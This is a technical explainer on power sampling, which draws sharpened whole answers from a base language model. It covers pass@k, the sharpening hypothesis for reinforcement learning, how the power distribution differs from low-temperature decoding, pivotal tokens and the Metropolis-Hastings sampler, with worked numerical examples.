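# Power sampling: drawing sharpened answers from a base language model to test for hidden ability

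## Base models, decoding and the claim of hidden ability

Power sampling draws answers from a language model so that texts with a high probability under the model appear more often than they would under ordinary sampling. It needs no further training, only extra computation during generation. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (October 2025), Karan and Du applied it to questions in mathematics, coding and science, and reported much higher scores than the same models reached under ordinary sampling. If changing the sampling procedure can raise scores that much, a standard test may understate a model's ability.

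Most of the models discussed here are base models. A base model has been pretrained to predict the next piece of text over a very large corpus, and has had no later training on instructions or rewards. Karan and Du also count Phi-3.5-mini-instruct as a base model, although it has had instruction training, so "base" sometimes means only "before the reinforcement learning under comparison".

### The probability of a whole text

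A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The probability a model gives a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.36. This relation is exact, so drawing tokens one after another from the model's probabilities is the same as drawing whole texts from its distribution over texts.

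Long answers have very small probabilities. Karan and Du report an average of about 600 tokens for one model's answers to competition mathematics problems. At a typical probability of 0.8 per token, an answer of that length has a probability of roughly 10⁻⁵⁸. How many times likelier one text is than another matters far more than the absolute probability of either. In practice, software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

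Computing the probability a model assigns to a given text takes little computation, but finding the most likely text can be hard. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) shows that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model. A model could therefore conceivably assign high probability to a good answer that the usual decoding procedures fail to find.

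### Greedy choice, temperature and top-p

Decoding turns a model's next-token probabilities into text. Pure sampling does this by drawing each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that this method produced incoherent text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but have enough combined probability that sampling regularly picks one, which disrupts the text that follows.

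The common remedies all shift probability towards the front-runners. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token every time. Temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1; a temperature T below 1 favours likely tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced under the name nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales. For a vocabulary of four tokens the effect looks like this:

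| Token | Model's probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

Each method works on one token at a time. Greedy decoding may not produce the most likely text overall, because a likely first token can lead only to unlikely continuations.

The most probable text is not always a good one. Holtzman and colleagues also tried beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. Asked to continue a story about unicorns, GPT-2 Large repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, because each repetition made the phrase more probable. Open-ended prose like this has many acceptable continuations. High probability may be a better guide on tasks with a right answer, and power sampling depends on that being true.

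Default decoding settings also vary between papers and tasks. The evaluation suite in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open methods for training models after pretraining, uses greedy decoding for mathematics and a temperature of 0.8 for code. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.95. A model may rarely or never produce an answer under one of these defaults but produce it readily under another.

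### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability q per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, print three programming problems that their model, Codex, solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. Treated as a tiny benchmark, they give:

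| Chance of success in one attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The same model scores 36% or 80%, depending on how many attempts count.

Because q is unknown in practice, Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k by drawing n samples per problem, counting the c correct ones and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 200 samples and one success, this gives a pass@100 of 0.5, because a random half of the samples contains the successful one half the time. Substituting c/n for q in the simpler formula gives 0.39, and they show that this shortcut is biased.

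The best temperature depends on k. For a model of 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at temperature 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, because many attempts help only if they differ. Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the k. It measures what repeated sampling can find, rather than what a user would get by asking once.

Four benchmarks recur in this literature. The last column gives the change in score when one more problem comes out right.

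| Benchmark | Problems | Content | One problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | Competition mathematics, a random subset of the 5,000 test problems in the MATH dataset | 0.2 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | Handwritten Python tasks, with 7.7 unit tests each on average | 0.6 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology | 0.5 points |
| AIME | Usually 30 per year | American Invitational Mathematics Examination; every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 | 3.3 points |

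Pass@k is better evidence of ability on some benchmarks in this table than on others. Passing a full set of unit tests by luck is close to impossible, but a GPQA question has four options, so ten blind guesses include the right one 94% of the time. A high pass@10 on GPQA is therefore almost no evidence of ability.

### Reinforcement learning and the sharpening hypothesis

The usual way to raise such scores is to train the model further. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates answers to problems, a program checks each answer against the known solution or a set of tests, and training makes the answers that pass more probable. *Tulu 3*, which introduced the name RLVR, gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and penalizes the model for drifting too far from the starting model.

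The most often used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of answers to each question (64 in that paper), scores them, then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group of eight contains two correct answers, scored 1, and six wrong ones, scored 0, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network of similar size to estimate the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean.

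If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the mean and the group gives no signal at all. On any one question, then, GRPO can build only on correct answers that already turn up in the samples. (Training on other questions can still change the model enough for the first correct answer to appear later.)

This makes the sharpening hypothesis plausible from the start. The hypothesis is that RLVR mainly moves probability towards outputs the base model already makes fairly likely, and adds few or no new ones. *DeepSeekMath* contains an early version. It compared its model before and after reinforcement learning and found that training improved the accuracy of a majority vote among K answers but not pass@K. It concluded that training had made correct answers more likely when they were already among the model's candidates, and had not improved "fundamental capabilities". *Rewarding the Unlikely*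 (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) later identified a "rank bias" in GRPO, which reinforces correct solutions that are already probable more than it reinforces rare ones.

The best-known support for the hypothesis comes from Yue and colleagues, who found that base models overtook their trained versions once k was large enough. The hypothesis is still disputed. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used reinforcement learning to implement both sharpening and training on task rewards, and got only limited gains from sharpening.

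### Karan and Du's claim

Karan and Du reasoned that if reinforcement learning does little more than sharpen the base distribution, sampling directly from a sharpened distribution should give similar scores. They used the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each complete text to a power alpha greater than 1 and then rescales. This target depends only on the base model and alpha, so the procedure needs no training, dataset or verifier to mark the answers. They reported scores close to GRPO's on MATH500 and above them on HumanEval, and concluded that base models are much more capable in a single attempt than current sampling methods reveal. In their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they refer to "strong yet apparently hidden capabilities" but note that how far sharpening dominates can depend on the setting.

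The hypothesis supports the method less strongly than it seems to, because RLVR uses a checker to sharpen towards correct answers, while the power distribution sharpens towards probable ones. The two agree only where probable answers tend to be correct, which is an empirical matter and can vary by model and task. Huang and colleagues, who used the word "sharpening" for this kind of self-improvement ten months before Karan and Du, have some direct evidence that probable answers do tend to be correct. Among answers sampled from Phi-3.5-mini on the MATH dataset, the correct ones had noticeably higher probability than the incorrect ones.

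Even if power sampling matches GRPO on a benchmark, reinforcement learning might still have added something new, because two procedures can reach the same average score by solving different problems.

Huang and colleagues also explain in what sense an ability could be hidden. A model that improves with no outside feedback cannot be gaining information, so any improvement has to come from "hidden knowledge" that was already in the model but took a lot of computation to extract.

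### Three senses of "hidden"

An answer "hidden by default decoding" could be one that the model never produces, produces rarely, or produces unreliably, and a rise in score means something different in each case.

In principle, a language model can produce any text, because pure sampling gives every token some probability, however tiny. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution if the number of samples, k, were astronomically large. A usable meaning of "the model never solves this problem" is therefore "it does not solve it within a practical number of attempts". If 1,024 samples contain no success, the success rate is probably below 0.3%, and the experiment cannot establish more than that. Sharpening is unlikely to help here, because raising a negligible probability to a power shrinks it further relative to the probabilities of more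 likely answers.

Greedy decoding and top-p sampling give some of a model's possible outputs zero probability. A model might solve a problem in 45% of samples drawn from its unmodified distribution but fail it every time under greedy decoding, because the greedy path leads to a wrong answer. The decoder causes that failure, and a few such samples would reveal the ability without any special method.

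Codex's third problem, with a success rate of 0.005, is a fair example of "rarely", since a test with one sample per problem misses the solution 199 times out of 200. Rare success is the sense that best fits the phrase "hidden ability", provided the correct answers come from valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked this by hand. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that their base model solved in under 5% of attempts. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one chain of reasoning was valid. On the 2024 AIME, the same was true for 5 of 6 problems, with a seventh too ambiguous to call. The samples are small, but they suggest that most of these successes were more than lucky guesses.

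A model that answers a question correctly in 17% or 50% of attempts is merely unreliable, and ordinary evaluation already captures this as a mediocre pass@1. Some of the unreliability may have little to do with reasoning. Yue and colleagues note that base models often give unformatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no worked examples. In *Tulu 3*, extracting the final answer more leniently sometimes raised MATH scores by up to 10 points.

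A benchmark average doesn't distinguish these cases. One model may always solve 250 of 500 problems and never solve the rest, while another may solve each of the 500 on half its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.9%. A sampler that raised the second model's pass@1 to 75% would make it much more useful to anyone who asks only once, but it wouldn't add to the problems the model could already solve.

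## The target: sharpening whole answers instead of single tokens

### The power distribution

The target of power sampling is a distribution over complete texts, meaning texts that finish with the model's end-of-text token. If p(x) is the probability that the base model gives a complete text x in response to some prompt, the power distribution gives it

π_α(x) = p(x)^α / Z, where Z = Σ p(y)^α over all complete texts y.

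Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for a real model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^3,000 different texts of 600 tokens. But Z cancels in the ratio of two texts' probabilities, and the base model can score both texts with little compute.

A text that is twice as likely as another under the base model is 4 times as likely at alpha = 2 and 16 times as likely at alpha = 4, the value that Karan and Du found best for reasoning tasks. The texts stay in the same order from most to least likely. At alpha = 1, the power distribution is the same as the base model's. As alpha goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the most likely text, or is split equally if several tie.

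Sharpening whole answers can help because a model can give the correct answer more probability than any single wrong answer and still usually produce a wrong one, as *Sharpen Without Search* (Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose one correct text has probability 0.3 and seven wrong texts have 0.1 each. Ordinary sampling produces the correct text 30% of the time. Sampling from the power distribution produces it 56% of the time at alpha = 2 and 92% at alpha = 4. If the text with probability 0.3 is wrong and one of the other seven is correct, sharpening lowers the correct text's probability from 10% to 6% at alpha = 2 and 1% at alpha = 4.

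*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) relates this target to reinforcement learning. When training maximises a reward r with a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the base model, the optimal model multiplies each text's base probability p(x) by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the reward is β(α − 1) log p(x), that factor equals p(x)^(α−1), and the optimum is the power distribution. Power sampling therefore aims at the distribution that reinforcement learning would produce if it rewarded texts for being probable under the base model.

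The optimum for a correctness reward instead multiplies the probability of every correct text by the same factor. If one correct text was 20 times as likely as another, it stays 20 times as likely, whereas the power distribution at alpha = 4 makes it 160,000 times as likely.

### Why low temperature is not enough

Sampling each token at temperature 1/α takes less compute, but it doesn't give the same result, even though it also raises probabilities to the power α. Karan and Du call the belief that the two methods are equivalent "a common misconception" and show why with a two-token example. Their probabilities add up to 0.90, so the figures here are rescaled to add up to 1. The vocabulary is a and b, every text has two tokens, and the model never writes aa.

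| Text | Base model | Power distribution, alpha = 2 | Temperature 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The most likely text is ab. The power distribution raises its probability from 0.44 to 0.55, while low-temperature sampling lowers it to 0.38. At alpha = 4, the two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.28. As alpha grows without limit, the power distribution always produces ab, while low-temperature sampling becomes greedy decoding, which never produces ab because it picks b first.

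Low temperature goes wrong at the first token. The base model starts with b 56% of the time, and squaring increases that share. But the 0.56 is the combined probability of two texts, each less likely than ab. Low temperature adds the probabilities of these two texts and then squares the total, which gives b a weight of (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314. The power distribution squares each text's probability before adding, which gives b a weight of 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157. Only one text starts with a, so a has a weight of 0.44² = 0.194 under both methods. Low temperature therefore favors b, while the power distribution favors a. Karan and Du's general proof also compares a sum of powers with a power of a sum.

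*Power-SMC* (2026) explains the difference through rescaling. The power distribution divides p(x)^α by the same Z for every text. Temperature sampling rescales at every token, so it divides p(x)^α by a product of local constants, one per position. Each constant is the sum of the possible next tokens' probabilities, each raised to the power α. It is close to 1 where the model is nearly certain what comes next, and small where the model is undecided. Dividing by these small constants gives texts that pass through uncertain positions relatively more weight at low temperature than under the power distribution. In the example, the constant for the second token is 1 after a and 0.5 after b, which doubles the weight of ba and bb.

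Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* that for any alpha above 1, the two methods give distributions that barely overlap for some models of two-token texts. In their example, the first token a has only one possible continuation, while the first token b is more likely but spreads its probability evenly over many continuations. The table below shows the case where b is ten times as likely as a and has 10,000 possible continuations. The last column converts each distribution's entropy, a standard measure of spread, into the number of equally likely texts that would have the same entropy.

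| Distribution | Chance of starting with a | Equivalent number of equally likely texts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.09 | 5,900 |
| Temperature 1/2 | 0.01 | 9,700 |
| Power distribution, alpha = 2 | 0.99 | 1.2 |

Lowering the temperature has sharpened the choice of each token but made the distribution over whole texts more spread out. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes the reverse case, a toy language model in which raising the per-token temperature lowers the entropy. Tempering whole texts avoids this problem because raising the temperature always increases the entropy.

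There is limited evidence on how much this matters for real models. Potraghloo and colleagues tested deepseek-math-7b-rl, a model already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Lowering its temperature from 1 to 1/4 left its MATH500 score unchanged at 47.1%. Training it to imitate approximate samples from its own power distribution raised the score by 4.4 points when they sampled at temperature 1, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 7.9. When they sampled both versions at temperature 1/4, the gain was 2.8 points, and the interval included zero. Sharpening whole texts therefore seems to have improved the score in a way that token-level sharpening didn't, but the estimate is rough because it comes from 200 problems, and the training also included a term that pulled the model towards low-temperature sampling.

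### Pivotal tokens

Karan and Du work out when the two methods would choose differently between two candidate tokens. Suppose one candidate, which they call a positive pivotal token, has total probability ε, all on a single continuation. The other, which they call a negative pivotal token, has total probability ε′, spread evenly over N continuations.

Low temperature compares ε^α with ε′^α, so it favours whichever candidate has the larger total. The power distribution compares ε^α with N × (ε′/N)^α, which equals ε′^α / N^(α−1). Taking roots, the power distribution favours the positive token while low temperature favours the negative one when

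ε′ / N^(1−1/α) < ε < ε′.

In the two-token example, ε is 0.44, ε′ is 0.56, and N and alpha are both 2. The lower limit is 0.56/√2, or about 0.40, so 0.44 falls inside the range.

The range gets very wide as N grows. This table shows how many times likelier the negative token can be before the power distribution favours it too:

| Continuations of the negative token | alpha = 2 | alpha = 4 | Limit of large alpha |
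|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

When an answer is several hundred tokens long, a token can have far more than ten thousand possible continuations. At large alpha, a token's chance of being chosen depends mainly on the probability of the single most likely text it can lead to, and hardly at all on the token's total probability.

Sharpening whole answers could help with reasoning because a solution usually contains a few choices that settle much of what follows, such as whether to prove something by induction or by contradiction. Karan and Du take the term "pivotal token" from the technical report on Microsoft's Phi-4 model, where it means a token that substantially changes the chance of a correct final answer. Suppose the most common opening leaves the model's probability scattered over many half-plausible continuations, while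 a rarer opening leads to one highly probable derivation. Low temperature makes the common opening even more common, but the power distribution can favor the rarer one. Karan and Du describe this as an "implicit bias towards planning".

I would put this more cautiously than Karan and Du do, since "positive" and "negative" here refer only to probability. A token that begins a common mistake can be a positive pivotal token if a stock derivation follows from it, and a token that begins a correct answer with many equally good completions can be a negative one. For the power distribution to help, the model has to be more confident about what comes next when it is on the right track than when it isn't. That may often be true in mathematics and code, but the condition doesn't establish it. Karan and Du also cite work in which sharp "critical windows", short stretches where a few tokens strongly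 influence the outcome, correlate strongly with reasoning failures. That is a good reason to care about early choices, but it doesn't show that the more confident branch is correct.

### The lookahead factor

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive an exact formula for the difference between the two methods at each token. Take a partial text (the prefix), a candidate next token v, and some way of finishing the text after v (the rest). The base model's probability for the whole text splits into three factors:

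p(prefix, v, rest) = p(prefix) × p(v | prefix) × p(rest | prefix, v)

To get the power distribution's weight for v, raise this to the power alpha and add up over every possible rest. The factor p(prefix)^α is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the weights are rescaled. That leaves

π_α(v | prefix) ∝ p(v | prefix)^α × ζ(v), where ζ(v) = Σ p(rest | prefix, v)^α over all possible rests.

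The first factor is the ordinary low-temperature weight. The second, ζ(v), is the lookahead factor, which Talwar and colleagues call the "twist". It equals 1 if v has only one possible continuation and falls towards 0 as the probability spreads over more continuations. With N equally likely continuations, ζ(v) equals N^(1−α), which gives the pivotal-token condition again.

In the two-token example, ζ is 1 for a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for b. Multiplying the low-temperature weights of 0.194 and 0.314 by these factors gives 0.194 and 0.157. After rescaling, the probability of a is 0.55.

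The lookahead factor can change the probabilities of the first token even when it doesn't change which token is favoured. In an example from Potraghloo and colleagues, the model starts with token a 60% of the time and with token b otherwise. After a, it gives one second token a probability of 90%, while after b it splits evenly between two. The lookahead factors at alpha = 2 are 0.82 for a and 0.5 for b. Both methods favour a, but low-temperature sampling starts with b 31% of the time, compared with 21% under the power distribution.

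The two methods agree exactly at the last token. Nothing follows it, so the only possible continuation is empty and has probability 1, which makes the lookahead factor ζ equal to 1 for every candidate. The methods also agree at any earlier token where all the candidates have the same ζ, because rescaling cancels a common factor. Ji and colleagues note that the power distribution approaches the low-temperature one as the remaining text gets shorter. The choices where lookahead can matter most therefore tend to come early in an answer, when a lot of text can still follow.

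ζ is also hardest to compute for the early decisions, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the length still to be written. Ji and colleagues rewrite ζ as the average of p(rest)^(α−1) over continuations sampled from the base model, so it can be estimated from trial continuations. They describe ζ as reflecting the average quality of what follows a token, although the formula contains only probabilities.

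### What else the target rewards

An individual text tends to be less likely the longer it is. Ten more tokens, each with probability 0.8, multiply its weight by about 0.11 at alpha = 1 and by about 0.00013 at alpha = 4.

Each long text is improbable under the base model, but there are so many of them that their combined probability can still be large. When every probability is raised to the fourth power, the number of long texts no longer makes up for how improbable each one is.

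The lookahead factor shows where this would happen during generation. Nothing follows the end-of-text token, so its lookahead factor is always 1, the largest possible value. Suppose the model has reached a point where it stops with probability 0.1. Otherwise it writes one particular token and then ten more, each chosen from two options with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At temperature 1/4 it would stop there about 0.015% of the time. Under the power distribution with alpha = 4 it would stop 52% of the time. If stopping there cuts off the solution, sampling correctly from the power distribution makes the answer worse.

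The preference for short texts doesn't show up under every definition. Zhou and colleagues define a separate power distribution for each length, so each distribution only compares texts of equal length. *Power-SMC* defines a single distribution over texts that finish with an end-of-text token, so it can favor short texts over long ones. The second definition is closer to what a user wants, since a real answer can stop at any point.

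Researchers had met this problem in machine translation well before power sampling. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find a translation model's most probable output. For more than half of the sentences in an English–German test set, that output was the empty translation. The usual approximate search had hidden the fault by failing to find the most probable output. In another well-known example, Holtzman and colleagues got looping text from GPT-2 with beam search.

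Repetition has a similar cause, because adding another copy of a phrase that is already highly probable lowers a text's weight very little. A hundred tokens at probability 0.99 multiply the weight by 0.37 at alpha = 1 and by 0.018 at alpha = 4. A hundred tokens of ordinary prose at 0.8 multiply it by about 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻³⁹. A text that has to continue therefore loses by far the least weight by repeating itself.

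These findings are about older models and their most probable outputs, which correspond to the limit of large alpha. They don't prove that a modern model at alpha = 4 would give empty or looping answers to mathematics problems. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning may make an immediate stop so improbable that sharpening wouldn't favour it. Still, when Talwar and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, towards the power distribution, its answers became very short. They argue that avoiding this takes a strong prior on answer length, such as the one instruction training provides.

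Karan and Du's results seem to contradict the target's preference for short texts. Their power-sampled answers on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the same model under ordinary sampling. Either the preference is weak on these problems, or the sampler stopped well short of its target. Average length isn't enough to determine which. Their likelihood plots aren't either, because they show log-probability averaged over each answer's length, while the target depends on the total.

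Potraghloo and colleagues' training method does not let the target alone determine answer length. A candidate that has finished keeps losing weight at the average rate of the unfinished ones, so stopping early brings no advantage. This is sensible, but it modifies the power distribution, and anyone who uses a similar correction should say so when reporting a result.

The power distribution also sharpens the probabilities of whole texts rather than final answers, so an answer loses probability when it is spread over many wordings. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 80% of the time, spread over 80 wordings with probability 0.01 each, and a wrong answer 20% of the time, always in the same words. Ordinary sampling is right 80% of the time, but sampling from the power distribution is right only 17% of the time at alpha = 2 and 0.05% at alpha = 4. These numbers are extreme, but real solutions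 do vary in wording, in the order of steps and in how much working they show, and the power distribution raises the probability of each variation to the power alpha separately.

The target also treats all tokens alike. A choice between two synonyms with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 changes a text's weight by as much as a choice between a valid and an invalid step with the same probabilities. A 600-token answer may contain only a few choices that affect the reasoning, and the rest of its weight comes from how predictable the wording is.

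### Older uses of the same idea

Raising a whole distribution to a power is much older than language models. In statistical physics, the probability that a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E is proportional to exp(−E/T). If we define the energy of a text x as −log p(x), the base model is this system at temperature 1, and the power distribution is the same system at temperature 1/α. Cooling concentrates a physical system in its lowest-energy states, which here are the most likely texts. Per-token temperature uses the same formula but applies it separately at each position, which causes the problem in the two-token example.

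Statisticians call such distributions "annealed" or "tempered", and Karan and Du credit Neal's *Annealed Importance Sampling* (1998). These distributions are usually used to keep a sampler from getting stuck on one peak of a distribution that has several. An exponent below 1 flattens the peaks so that the sampler can move between them, and the exponent then rises to 1, which restores the original distribution. Power sampling instead uses an exponent above 1, and the sharpened distribution is itself the target. Karan and Du note that others had already sampled from sharpened distributions with diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, and that this approach is particularly popular for designing proteins.

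Shih and colleagues also applied the idea to language models in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023). They called the per-token method "myopic" and set out to temper the probability of the whole sequence. The two methods also differ at high temperatures. In the two-token example, a very high per-token temperature gives ab a probability of 1/2 and ba and bb 1/4 each, because it evens out the probabilities at each position. Tempering whole texts gives each of the three a probability of 1/3.

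Their method fine-tunes the model on an objective that depends on the temperature, after which sampling takes no more compute than usual. They tried it on an image model, a character-level text model and large language models. Karan and Du were therefore not the first to aim for this target, but their method leaves the model unchanged.

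## Running the Metropolis-Hastings sampler

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with Metropolis-Hastings (MH), a method that Metropolis and colleagues published in 1953 and Hastings extended in 1970. MH needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities, so it doesn't have to compute Z. The sampler starts from one text, then repeatedly proposes a changed version and either moves to it or keeps the current text. The resulting series of texts is a Markov chain, in which each text depends only on the one before it. If the chain runs for long enough, the text it ends on is a sample from the target distribution.

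### The algorithm

Karan and Du build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens, as follows:

1. Extend the current text by one block, using the base model at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the answer so far, with every position equally likely.
3. Keep everything before that position and regenerate everything from there to the end of the current block. The result is the candidate.
4. Compute an acceptance probability from the probabilities of the old and new endings.
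5. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is no larger than the acceptance probability, the candidate becomes the current text. Otherwise the current text stays as it was.
6. Do steps 2 to 5 ten times, then return to step 1 for the next block.

The output is the text that is current after the last step. It may not be the most likely text the sampler came across.

Step 2 covers the whole answer so far, so earlier blocks can still be revised. When the text is 960 tokens long, one step in five cuts in the first block. Only 2% of steps cut in the first 20 tokens, where the model may have chosen its approach to the problem, so the chance of at least one such cut in ten steps is 19%. For this reason, later samplers choose the position less evenly.

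### The acceptance probability

Call the current text x and the candidate x′. The sampler accepts the candidate with probability

A = min{1, [π_α(x′) × q(x | x′)] / [π_α(x) × q(x′ | x)]}

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. Once the sampler has picked a position, this is the probability that the proposal model generates the new ending after the shared beginning. The reverse term, q(x | x′), is the probability that it generates the old ending after the same beginning.

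The π terms favour the more likely text. The q terms correct for how often the proposal model writes each text. Without them, texts that it proposes often would be overrepresented in the output.

Z divides both π_α(x′) and π_α(x), so it cancels, and so does the probability of the shared beginning. Only the endings remain. Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng (2026), in *PreSTO*, write the result in logarithms, which is also how a program should compute it:

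log A = min{0, α × [log p(new ending) − log p(old ending)] + log q(old ending) − log q(new ending)}

Each term is a sum over tokens, so the program has to store two log-probabilities for every token in the current text, one under the base model and one under the proposal model.

### What the chain needs in order to converge

MH converges to its target if the chain is irreducible and aperiodic. A chain is irreducible if it can get from any text to any other text that has non-zero probability under the target, in one or more steps. It is aperiodic if its returns to a text aren't restricted to fixed intervals. A chain that could only alternate between two texts would not be aperiodic, because the text it ended on would depend on whether the number of steps was odd or even.

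For a sampler that regenerates endings, Zhou and colleagues say this requires a proposal model that gives non-zero probability to every token the base model could write. The random position where regeneration starts must also sometimes be the first token, so that the sampler can redraw the whole answer. Any text can then follow any other in a single step. The chain is aperiodic because a regenerated ending can match the old one, leaving the text unchanged.

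The second requirement is easy to break by accident. If a program numbers the answer's tokens from 0 but draws positions from 1 upwards, it can never change the first token. Even a correct program is guaranteed to converge to the target distribution only in the long run, and ten steps per block may not be enough.

### Why the text grows in blocks

The sampler could instead write a full-length answer first and then revise it. Karan and Du avoid this because every step would work on the full length, and because the number of steps an MH chain needs from a poor starting point can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

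Karan and Du build the text in blocks of 192 tokens, which gives the sampler a series of easier targets. The first target is the power distribution over texts of 192 tokens, the second is over texts of 384 tokens, and the sixteenth reaches the length limit of 3,072. After the first stage, each one starts from the text the previous stage produced, extended by one block. Their pseudocode labels the target in the acceptance step with the previous stage's number, but the calculation has to cover the whole text up to the end of the current block, as it does in Zhou and colleagues' version.

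The intermediate targets differ from the final one in how they weight text, as well as in length. The stage for the first 192 tokens weights each opening by its own probability raised to the power alpha, and leaves out the lookahead factor for everything that comes after. This stage gives a high weight to an opening that is very likely in itself but spreads its probability over many different continuations, although the full power distribution might give it little weight. Later stages can correct this only by cutting near the start and accepting a rewrite of nearly the whole text. Only the last target would matter with unlimited steps, but with ten steps per block the early targets probably influence the result too.

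### Proposals at temperature 1/α

Karan and Du generate both the extensions and the candidates from the base model at temperature 1/α, which greatly simplifies the acceptance probability. At each position, let S be the sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to the power α. Temperature sampling divides by S, so a token with probability p under the base model has probability p^α / S under the proposal model. Dividing p^α by this proposal probability gives S for every token. *Power-SMC* uses the same identity for a different sampler.

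Multiplying over all the positions in each ending gives

A = min{1, (product of S along the new ending) / (product of S along the old ending)}

This table gives S for several kinds of position. The last column shows how often the sampler would accept a candidate with that kind of position in place of a 0.9/0.1 split in the current text, if the rest of the two products were equal.

| Next-token probabilities | S at alpha = 4 | Chance of acceptance in place of 0.9/0.1 |
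|---|---|---|
| One certain token | 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.656 | 100% |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.248 | 38% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.125 | 19% |
| Four equal tokens | 0.016 | 2.4% |
| Ten equal tokens | 0.001 | 0.15% |

Suppose the current text has one step with two equally likely tokens, and the candidate instead has a step where the two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The ratio is 0.656/0.125, or 5.2, so the sampler always accepts the candidate. For the reverse move, the ratio is 0.19, so the sampler accepts 19% of the time.

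The probability of the chosen token doesn't appear in this ratio. A candidate that takes the unlikely branch of a 0.9/0.1 split gets the same factor, 0.656, as one that takes the likely branch. The temperature has already accounted for the difference, because at α = 4 the proposal model takes the unlikely branch only once in about 6,600 tries. The acceptance step adds a comparison of how uncertain the model was along the two endings. In *Power-SMC*'s terms, log S is (1 − α) times the Rényi entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of its spread.

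The value of S at the cut cancels from the ratio because both texts are the same up to that point. The sampler therefore always accepts when it regenerates only the last token. This fits the earlier result that low-temperature sampling and the power distribution agree at the last token.

In the two-token example at alpha = 2, S for the second token is 1 after a and 0.5 after b. The sampler therefore makes the correction by accepting every proposed move from ba or bb to ab, but only half of the proposed moves away from ab. It starts from a low-temperature sample, which is ab 38% of the time. The probability of ab rises to 44% after one step and 55% after ten, which matches the power distribution. From then on, moves into and out of ab are equally frequent, each occurring on about 8.5% of steps.

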